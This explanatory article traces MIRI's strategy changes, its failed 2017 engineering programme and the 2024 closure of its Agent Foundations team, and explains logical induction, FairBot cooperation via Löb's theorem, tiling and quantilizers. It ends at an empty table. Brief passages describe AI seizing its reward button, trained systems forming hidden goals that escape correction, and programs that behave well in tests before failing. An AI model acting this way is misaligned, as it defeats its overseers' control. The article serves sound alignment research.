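# Why MIRI ended its agent foundations research and began campaigning for a halt to superintelligence

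## MIRI and its changes of strategy before 2023

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research and public outreach meant to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. For about a decade it was the main center for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In 2023 MIRI made its top priority an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and at the end of June 2024 its Agent Foundations team left. MIRI had already changed its strategy at least four times before 2023, and its leaders had lost faith in their main technical plan by the end of 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

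Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares used a very similar definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the introduction to MIRI's first technical agenda (reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*). Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. MIRI (2019) said it wanted to understand how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals.

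MIRI thinks this is hard because developers can build a very capable system without understanding what it is trying to do. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) compared AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, yet it produced humans who want things that only roughly correlated with spreading genes, and who later invented birth control. Developers make most current AI by gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a system's internal numbers in small steps until its outputs score well. Soares feared that a system trained this way could likewise develop internal targets very different from the ones its trainers selected for. If it were also far more capable than people, they could not correct it or switch it off, and nothing in its goals would give it a reason to keep them alive. This is what MIRI means by loss of control, and its "About" page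 calls extinction the default outcome.

Three people appear throughout this history. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and shaped most of its ideas. He left school after eighth grade, taught himself computer science and, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, originally wanted to build a general AI himself. Nate Soares was executive director from 2015 to 2023 and then became president. Malo Bourgon was helping to run its administration by 2013, was chief operating officer by 2017 and became chief executive in 2023.

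### From speeding AI up to making it safe

Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to a strategy update by Bourgon (MIRI, 2024), the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into what he called the Friendly AI problem and concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003, the institute turned to what is now called alignment.

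The early documents suggest a more gradual turn. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose on the institute's first tax filings as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2001 Yudkowsky published a long document on designing such a system. So the founders were thinking about safety from early on. They gave up the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would more or less learn to behave well on its own, and with it the wish to hurry. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled realising that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to do what he had planned.

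Between about 2006 and 2012 the institute put most of its effort into trying to create communities and fields of study that would take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the community site LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also co-founded and organised the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies.

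### Research in place of outreach from 2013

In 2013 the institute took its present name and dropped most of these activities. Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute's rationality training moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI had several reasons for this decision, which it would reverse ten years later. It doubted that more outreach would add much, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge had begun to address the public on the same subject and had more prestige than MIRI. It believed that it had an advantage in the technical work, where Yudkowsky had done more than anyone. It also expected mathematics to spread more easily than strategic argument, because a mathematician can work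 on a precisely stated problem without first accepting any view about the future of AI. It reported as an encouraging sign that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog.

Yudkowsky was blunter when he spoke with Holden Karnofsky in October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems and to find enough money to pay them.

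MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in 2014 and added a machine learning agenda two years later. The second agenda is easy to confuse with later work because of its name and date. According to MIRI (2016), the machine learning agenda dealt chiefly with error tolerance, roughly how to keep a system's mistakes from becoming disasters, and value specification, or how to state what the system should aim at. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch were among those who worked on it.

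In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares graded each area of the public research from 1, for limited progress, to 5, for sizable progress. For 2016 he gave logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, two closely related topics in agent foundations, a 5, as he had predicted. Error tolerance got a 1 and value specification a 2; he had predicted a 3 for both. Soares was the director grading his own institute, and he measured results against what MIRI cared about, so the grades are weak evidence of practical use. But they show that, by MIRI's own standards, agent foundations was not in visible trouble when the leaders began to consider other approaches.

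### The engineering programme of 2017 to 2020

MIRI changed its strategy because its senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, might arrive sooner than they had believed. In the same 2017 update, they pointed to the growing money and talent in the field and to AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human Go players without, in their view, any large new idea. The researchers had no consensus, and MIRI still gave medium-to-high probability to scenarios in which nobody had built AGI by 2035. On average, though, they thought an earlier arrival moderately more likely than they had a year or two before.

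MIRI therefore started another research programme alongside agent foundations, based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious part was a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation, meaning a general alternative to gradient descent for producing capable systems, one that would be transparent and alignable from the start. The researchers also tried to work out parts of thinking that could be fully transparent as thinking, and ran experiments on alignment problems deeper than any yet put into a computer environment. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that appeals to mathematicians, and built software to test their intuitions quickly.

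Soares judged the research by what he called deconfusion, which meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He did not claim that the work would compete with ordinary machine learning, and he wrote that most people outside MIRI would probably find it of academic interest only. His example of deconfusion was infinity. A child who asks what remains when infinity is subtracted from both sides of an equation is confused much as the best mathematicians of 1700 were, but a student today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700, and that nobody could align a powerful system while they remained so.

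The new research appealed to MIRI, which was in a hurry, because engineers could help with it. Agent foundations had depended on a rare sort of mathematician, but Soares believed that good programmers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) planned to hire around ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. By December 2019 it had nearly done so and expected a research team of 20 by February 2020. Its spending rose from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019.

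### Research closed by default

MIRI kept most of this work private. Under a policy that Soares explained in 2018 and called "nondisclosed-by-default", results stayed internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific gain in safety.

Soares's first reason was that explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he did not think outsiders got much from them. He also worried that a real understanding of alignment would help people build more powerful AI, though he could not tell how great this danger was. He compared two earlier ideas to explain why. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed bounds on the error, makes computations safer but no faster. If insights about alignment were like that, MIRI ought to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, however, was central to how researchers arrived at modern machine learning,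 and nobody could have foreseen this when it was new. Soares conceded that the worry matters less if AGI is close, since a new theory would have little time to influence anyone's designs, but he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case. His last reason was that researchers who had to ask whether each thought was fit to publish were avoiding having the thought at all. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats.

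Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks: harder recruitment, less outside criticism, and donors who could not see what they were paying for. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that several donors had either objected to the policy or said they lacked the evidence to compare MIRI with other causes. The loss of outside criticism is harder to measure and may have mattered more, because almost no one except the people running the programme could tell how it was going.

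### The verdict of December 2020

Their reports became less optimistic over two years. In November 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) described progress as steady and significant, though slower than the institute would have liked. In December 2019, Soares still felt less confused each week and believed the work was on a productive track. But he was disappointed that he had spent so much time repairing his own frameworks and that the exciting results had not come.

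A year later he gave the project up. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He was again partly concerned about time, because work that might eventually succeed was of no use to him if AGI came first. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

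This programme overlapped with agent foundations in time and purpose but differed in most other respects. People who say MIRI's research failed often treat the two as one.

| | Agent foundations | The 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Period at MIRI | Main focus from 2013; continued until mid-2024 | Main focus from 2017 to 2020 |
| Object | The basic theory of reasoning and decision for an agent inside its world | New, transparent foundations for building AI, as an alternative to gradient descent |
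| Method | Mathematics and philosophy | Software and experiments, guided by abstract theory |
| People it needed | A rare kind of mathematician | Mathematicians and software engineers |
| Openness | Partly public | Technical details kept private |
| Position in December 2020 | Still under way | "Largely failed", in Soares's words |

Soares wrote "largely failed" about the programme in the right-hand column, so it would be wrong to quote the phrase as MIRI's judgement on agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public research of the year. Both are theoretical work on the kind of problems that agent foundations studies.

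There is some basis for the confusion. Soares had described the 2017 programme as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles, and had said that readers unimpressed by the results of agent foundations would probably not care for the new work either. In 2020, MIRI's research leaders wrote that they also remained quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from anyone, so they had no rival approach to adopt. They had never announced that agent foundations had failed, but they did not return to it as an approach that would work in time.

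### Regrouping in 2021 and 2022

At the end of 2020 MIRI said it might house a range of different approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the 2017 programme forward in another form. None of these became a new main programme over the next two years. The leaders kept looking for better plans, held long written dialogues with other researchers, published their general views on the danger, and supported both research programmes on a smaller scale. The Agent Foundations team, which had been the centre of the institute a few years earlier, stayed the same size, and according to Bourgon's update MIRI made no effort to expand it.

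In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote publicly that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". ChatGPT came out a year later, so the public excitement of 2023 cannot be what first made MIRI's leaders pessimistic about the prospects of their own technical research.

Bourgon wrote that until shortly before the change of 2023, MIRI had much more hope in an alignment solution than in an international agreement to stop, even though the technical work had made little progress, because the obstacles to such an agreement seemed so obvious.

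## What agent foundations research was and what it produced

Agent foundations research addressed a gap in the standard theory of rational choice, which describes an agent that stands outside its environment, interacts with it through fixed inputs and outputs, and can compute whatever it needs. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it acts on, is far smaller than that world, and has limited time to think. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of good reasoning and good choice for an agent in this position, because they thought nobody could be confident in a very capable AI system without one.

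### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), by two members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team, surveyed the whole subject. It introduced the problem with two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can choose well by finding the input with the best output, without ever having to think about himself.

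Emmy, the example agent in "Embedded Agency", is part of the environment she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined function from actions to outcomes to work with, because her choice is itself a fact about that environment. She is too small to store an accurate model of it. She can change herself, for better or worse, and her parts may come to work against one another.

Theorists have a good mathematical model of Alexei in Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more, and takes the action with the highest weighted expected reward across all the programs. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer could run AIXI exactly, so AIXI can't be part of any of the computable worlds it reasons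 about. Hutter himself has worked on this problem with a colleague. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) is an attempt to state precisely, and to prove, the failures that researchers commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent.

Nobody has a comparable model of Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divided what is missing into four problems, which they said overlap heavily.

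MIRI's researchers used "decision theory" to mean the study of how an agent can compare actions when its own choice is part of the world it is modelling. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it assigns probability zero to taking the five. An agent usually evaluates an action by calculating how likely each result is given that action, which means dividing P(result and action) by P(action). For taking the five, this gives 0/0, so the agent cannot work out what would happen if it did. People have no trouble with this choice, so human decision-making must involve something the formal account leaves out.

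Embedded world-models are models of a world that is larger than the agent and contains it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a mapmaker has to draw the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. The mapmaker cannot draw an accurate map because the map affects the route. The agent's size is also a problem for Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of learning from evidence, which starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out one by one. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold even one complete and accurate entry on that list.

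Robust delegation is the problem of handing a goal to a successor more intelligent than the agent that builds it. For example, if AIXI's programmers tried to do this by pressing a reward button whenever AIXI did something they liked, AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what they want. Even an agent that just keeps learning faces the same problem, because its future self is also more capable and it cannot fully predict how that self will behave.

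Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside a single agent. An agent that builds houses may find it efficient to create a part that works only on stairs. If that part's only goal is to build stairs, it may do so at the expense of the house. An agent can also create such a part by accident, when it searches a large space of possible solutions and finds one that itself pursues a goal. Demski and Garrabrant illustrated this with evolution and the organisms it produced, the comparison Soares had used for gradient descent.

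### Logical induction

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that calculation alone could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, rather than something a person has to observe, such as whether a tossed coin came up heads. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

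*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners that cannot do this. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means that the reasoner gives the statement a 75 percent probability. The reasoner revises its prices every day and must buy and sell at those prices.

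The market also has a slow source of proofs and a population of traders. The source publishes a growing list of theorems; by day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a procedure that decides what to buy and sell based on the day and all prices so far. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

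Garrabrant and colleagues then defined what it means for a trader to exploit the market. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false to statements that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is published, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, and the most it could ever have lost is what it spent before that day.

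A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. The main theorem is that for any source of proofs, some computable procedure meets this criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The procedure therefore combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader cannot make a significant profit.

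For this to work, traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, the market could fail on a paradoxical statement, such as one that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought this statement below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would leave the market with no stable price. If the trader's orders change gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there.

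Many properties of good reasoning follow from this single criterion. Prices settle in the long run, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high on the same statement forever. The final prices obey the laws of probability. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims before he could prove them, once he had checked enough of the earlier ones.

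Distant digits of pi show how a reasoner prices statements when it can find no pattern. In one example, the positions of the digits grow so fast that no efficient trader can calculate the digits in time. For each digit, the statement that it is a 7 is already true or false. But if no efficient method can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. If prices stayed higher, a trader could profit by selling shares across a long run of digits, because nine in ten are not 7s. If prices stayed lower, it could profit by buying. The assumption that no such method exists for pi is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

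Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten others followed. They presented this as evidence that the criterion of being hard to exploit captures part of good mathematical reasoning. The properties the algorithm lacks include efficiency and concentrating on questions that matter for a decision. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

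The theorem is far from a method for aligning a neural network. It concerns an algorithm that its designers specified in full, and it does not show that gradient descent produces networks that meet the criterion. Even a proof that a network met the criterion would cover only the quality of the network's beliefs, and a system with excellent beliefs about mathematics can have any goals.

### Cooperation by proof

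An agent inside the world will also meet other agents that can predict what it does, possibly because they can read its program. MIRI's researchers studied this situation through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but each gets 2 points if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. When the players meet only once, the standard advice is to defect.

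*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers players that are computer programs and receive each other's source code before they choose. The project grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and never loses out to a defector. But this arrangement is very fragile. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

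Barasz and colleagues used a program they called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects if there is none. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, but it follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

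Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic:

*If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.*

The formula □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb showed that even a sound system can prove this formula only when it can also prove P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has five steps.

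1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first one does, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A. Both follow directly from the code, so arithmetic can prove them.
2. Together they give (□A and □B) → (A and B). If both statements have proofs, both are true.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 combine into □(A and B) → (A and B).
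5. This is exactly what Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of P. Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

So a proof that both programs cooperate exists, each program finds it, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. Mutual defection is not an equally good solution, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The argument still appears in papers, for example in an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

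FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. It can cooperate with programs whose code looks different from its own, including versions of itself in another programming language and some programs that search for proofs in another formal system. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could defect without penalty. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate. No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because an opponent can always reward or punish some arbitrary feature of another program's code.

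These results assume that the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability and can carry out enormously long proof searches. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if that length is great enough, and Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such bounded searches. But even these searches may be too long for any real computer. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their work implied that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They thought they had shown that a better decision theory was possible, but did not claim that it was practical.

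Löb's theorem can also lead a program to make an absurd choice, as Demski and Garrabrant showed with the two bills. Their agent searches for proofs about what it would receive for each bill. If it finds a proof that the five would bring more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". The agent would find the proof and take the five, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent's formal system can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem the statement does have a proof. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the smaller bill.

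Step 1 is the obstacle to using this kind of proof to control a trained network. The argument starts from a rule that FairBot's programmer wrote and that anyone can read in the code. A developer can inspect every number inside a neural network without finding such a rule, and a proof about how the network will behave in all relevant cases would have to start from those numbers. Cooperation between programs also doesn't make either of them safe for people, because two systems with harmful goals could use the same method to cooperate with each other.

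### Tiling and the Löbian obstacle

Tiling is the problem of determining when an agent will preserve some property, such as a safety constraint, while it modifies itself or builds successors. An AI system might keep only the parts of its design that matter for safety and change everything else. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski called tiling his main research programme and described it more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

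It is easier for an agent to copy a property to its successor than to trust a successor that is at least as intelligent as itself. If the original agent could predict everything its successor would do, it would hardly need the successor. It has to rely on general grounds instead, just as a driver can plan a route through a new city without planning each turn of the steering wheel.

For agents that reason by proof, LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust as the ability to prove that the conclusions of later agents will be true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in a 2013 draft why this is hard to achieve. Suppose an agent takes an action only when a formal system T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor does X, then T has proved "X is safe". To conclude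 that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent also needs to know that X is safe whenever T proves that it is.

This has the form □P → P, where P is "X is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only if T already proves that X is safe. The agent can therefore approve its successor's actions only if it has already checked them itself, which removes most of the reason for having a successor. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

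Adding a general principle to T that everything T proves is true does not help, because the principle would also cover false statements such as 0 = 1. It would give □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and Löb's theorem would then supply a proof of 0 = 1. From that contradiction T could prove anything, including that every action is safe. The agent could instead trust its successor by using a stronger system than the successor's, with an extra axiom that the successor's system is reliable. But the successor's own successor would then need a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before, whereas designers want successors that are more capable.

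An agent can also fail by trusting its future self too easily. Suppose it must finish a task at some point and assumes that its future self will do so. It then has no reason to do the task today. Tomorrow it will reason the same way, and the task never gets done. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox, and a satisfactory theory has to avoid both this and the Löbian obstacle. By 2019 the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any action above a certain threshold instead of looking for the best one.

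The obstacle comes from requiring proof, so probability may offer a way around it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reported that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning. This trust avoids contradiction because it is only an expectation that their later beliefs will tend to be better. But a logical inductor makes no decisions, so this result falls short of a tiling theorem. After Demski left MIRI, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an action's possible outcomes.

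Demski hoped that a full solution would identify the conditions under which AI systems want to preserve their safety-relevant properties. If a designer gave the first system the right properties and met those conditions, the designer would have good reason to expect later versions to keep them, even versions too complex to check. Demski also hoped that a solution would help people judge when they are justified in trusting an AI system. It would not show the designer how to give the first system the right properties, which is the part of alignment that developers of neural networks face now.

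Engineers can avoid some of the problem by restricting what a system may change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that can modify only a small component and some surrounding software, while the main model stays fixed. It accepts a change only if the change passes a statistical test, with a limit on the total risk of error. This is far more practical than a proof, but it relies on that restriction, whereas tiling research is about agents that can rewrite all of themselves.

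### How far the theorems are from trained systems

All three results concern idealised agents whose rules a researcher wrote down. Gradient descent, not a researcher, finds the rules that a neural network follows. To apply one of the theorems, someone would have to show that a trained network at least approximately meets the theorem's conditions, or find another way to build capable systems that meet them. MIRI's largely unsuccessful engineering programme of 2017 was partly an attempt to find another way to build such systems.

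Some of the work came closer to a usable tool. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which Demski and Garrabrant describe in their survey, limits how hard a system optimises. The designer starts with a range of actions for which the system's imperfect measure of value is too high by at most c on average. The system ranks these actions by that measure and picks at random from the top fraction f, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If it picks from the top 1 percent, for example, the expected overestimate is at most 100 times c. A system that always took the highest-ranked action would have no such limit, since that action might rank highest only because the measure was badly wrong about it.

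The quantilizer does not require anyone to read the system's reasoning, so it is easier to imagine using one with a neural network. But the designer still has to find a trustworthy range of actions and estimate c, and Demski and Garrabrant had no general method for either. Lowering f also seems to improve performance, possibly until the system suddenly fails. And nothing in particular leads a quantilizer to build successors that are also quantilizers, so it does not solve the tiling problem.

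Demski and Garrabrant also gave an argument about the limits of testing that bears directly on trained systems. Suppose that a safe program prints only 1s, and that a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a program of that length is safe, an observer who cannot understand the code has to wait as long as the slowest of these takes to print 0. As programs get longer, this waiting time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The argument shows that good behaviour in tests cannot, in general, rule out hidden exceptions of this kind, which is why understanding a system's internal workings would be so valuable. Because it concerns certainty about arbitrary programs, it does not show that trained networks are likely to contain such exceptions.

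Demski and Garrabrant knew that their work was far from practice. They did not expect future AI systems to be written in formal logic, or to cause disasters by failing puzzles about choosing between banknotes. They compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They took the puzzles as evidence that the basic concepts of agency were wrong, because those concepts broke down when the agent was part of its world. They thought it would be dangerous to build powerful systems with such concepts, and unlikely that developers would correct them while making AI more capable.

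On this view, the research could be worthwhile even if none of its theorems ever applied directly to a neural network, but the benefit would come late. Demski and Garrabrant planned to accumulate understanding until the alignment problem became more manageable, and they did not say how much understanding that would take. Meanwhile, MIRI's senior staff had believed since 2017 that they might have less time than they once thought.

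## How the team and the research funding ended in 2023 and 2024

MIRI's leaders closed the Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024, less than six months after publicly promising to continue alignment research. They had enough money to keep the team. They still supported some alignment research, contrary to what people sometimes claim online, but it is unclear how much.

### New leaders and a promise to continue

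Bourgon began running MIRI on a trial basis in February 2023. The change became official in June, and MIRI announced it in October. Soares, the new president, wrote that the change mostly formalised what was already happening, since Bourgon had handled daily operations for years. He added that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths until growing public attention to AI opened new political possibilities. In the same announcement, MIRI said it still supported various technical research programmes, but they were "no longer our top priority".

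Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said reflected the weight his views already had in its strategy. He, Soares and Bourgon had different ideas about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a research budget, in addition to what MIRI funded as an organisation. Although research was no longer its top priority, MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist, to manage its research, including building new teams.

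Bourgon made a more definite promise in the strategy update of 4 January 2024, writing that MIRI would "of course" continue its alignment research programmes, and that it was expanding the research team and exploring new ideas. However, research was now third among MIRI's three objectives, after policy and communications.

Bourgon weakened this promise in a footnote, adding that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. The two had set up the Agent Foundations team, but they now wanted people to find ways of enhancing human intelligence first, and to leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted.

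Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new order of priorities, and Bourgon printed her objection in another footnote. She accepted that outreach and policy work could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI had more to offer in research in the longer term. She was defending research in general rather than the Agent Foundations team's programme. She proposed more empirical staff and more technical work in support of regulation, such as work on safety standards, and suggested that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for this purpose.

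### The decision of early 2024

Over the next few months MIRI decided the team's future. Demski recalled in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the process took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and that grant applications and job hunting later took up more. He did not describe how the process worked, which outcome the team members preferred, or when the leaders decided.

In April, Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined MIRI's communications staff, revived its newsletter after a gap of almost two years. He repeated that MIRI was continuing to support "various technical research programs" and announced a new team that would research the technical side of AI regulation. The team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. Meanwhile, MIRI was considering what to do with its agent foundations researchers.

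MIRI announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team was ending. Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of the month and continue their work as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally "sponsored" the team, had grown more pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time. It also praised the team's "stellar work" over the years.

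A MIRI employee who answered questions about its 2025 fundraiser wrote that different people and groups there champion different projects, and that a project has little chance without an owner or people with a clear and ambitious vision. On this account, a team whose two sponsors had lost hope was in a weak position however good its results were. The same employee considered the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. This was a personal opinion, offered while MIRI was asking for donations, but it is consistent with the newsletter. Neither account suggests that MIRI closed the team because its work was poor.

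MIRI called the outcome "parting ways", which could describe a mutual decision. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August 2024 that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The accounts are compatible, since MIRI also wrote that its senior leadership had explored the options. At least one of the researchers took part in the discussion, but the leaders made the decision.

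### The alternatives MIRI rejected

MIRI said its leaders had considered alternatives, including giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group with restricted funding, meaning money reserved for its own work. The group would have been under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a nonprofit handles the money and legal status of a project that otherwise runs itself. MIRI gave AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, as an example of such an arrangement. Its only explanation for rejecting both alternatives was that parting ways "made the most sense".

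Demski gave some indirect evidence about the first option. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that it seemed better for him to continue roughly what he had been doing than to switch to something else. He did not say whether any of them took part in the decision, or whether his colleagues were told the same. But some people at MIRI apparently thought he would be more useful doing agent foundations elsewhere than doing other work.

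MIRI's refusal of fiscal sponsorship is harder to explain. If donors had given money specifically for the group, MIRI would not have had to pay the researchers from its reserves and would have contributed mostly administrative work. Sponsorship would also have helped the researchers raise money, because MIRI is a registered charity and American taxpayers could have deducted their gifts. When Demski started collecting donations through Patreon, where supporters pay a regular sum, a reader of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* advised him to apply through the funding site Manifund as well, so that donors could get this deduction.

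MIRI may have had reasons not to host the team. Hosting a group takes staff time, and some funders who liked the research might not have wanted any connection with a campaign to halt AI development. One outside supporter of the team first thought the separation was a serious mistake. After talking to the researchers, this supporter concluded that the team would be healthier in its own institution, where it could raise its own money and choose its own agenda, than in one that was not hopeful about its work. Any of these reasons may have influenced MIRI's leaders, but MIRI did not mention them.

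### Whether money forced the decision

MIRI's accounts make a shortage of money an unlikely explanation. MIRI gave these figures in its update at the end of 2024:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
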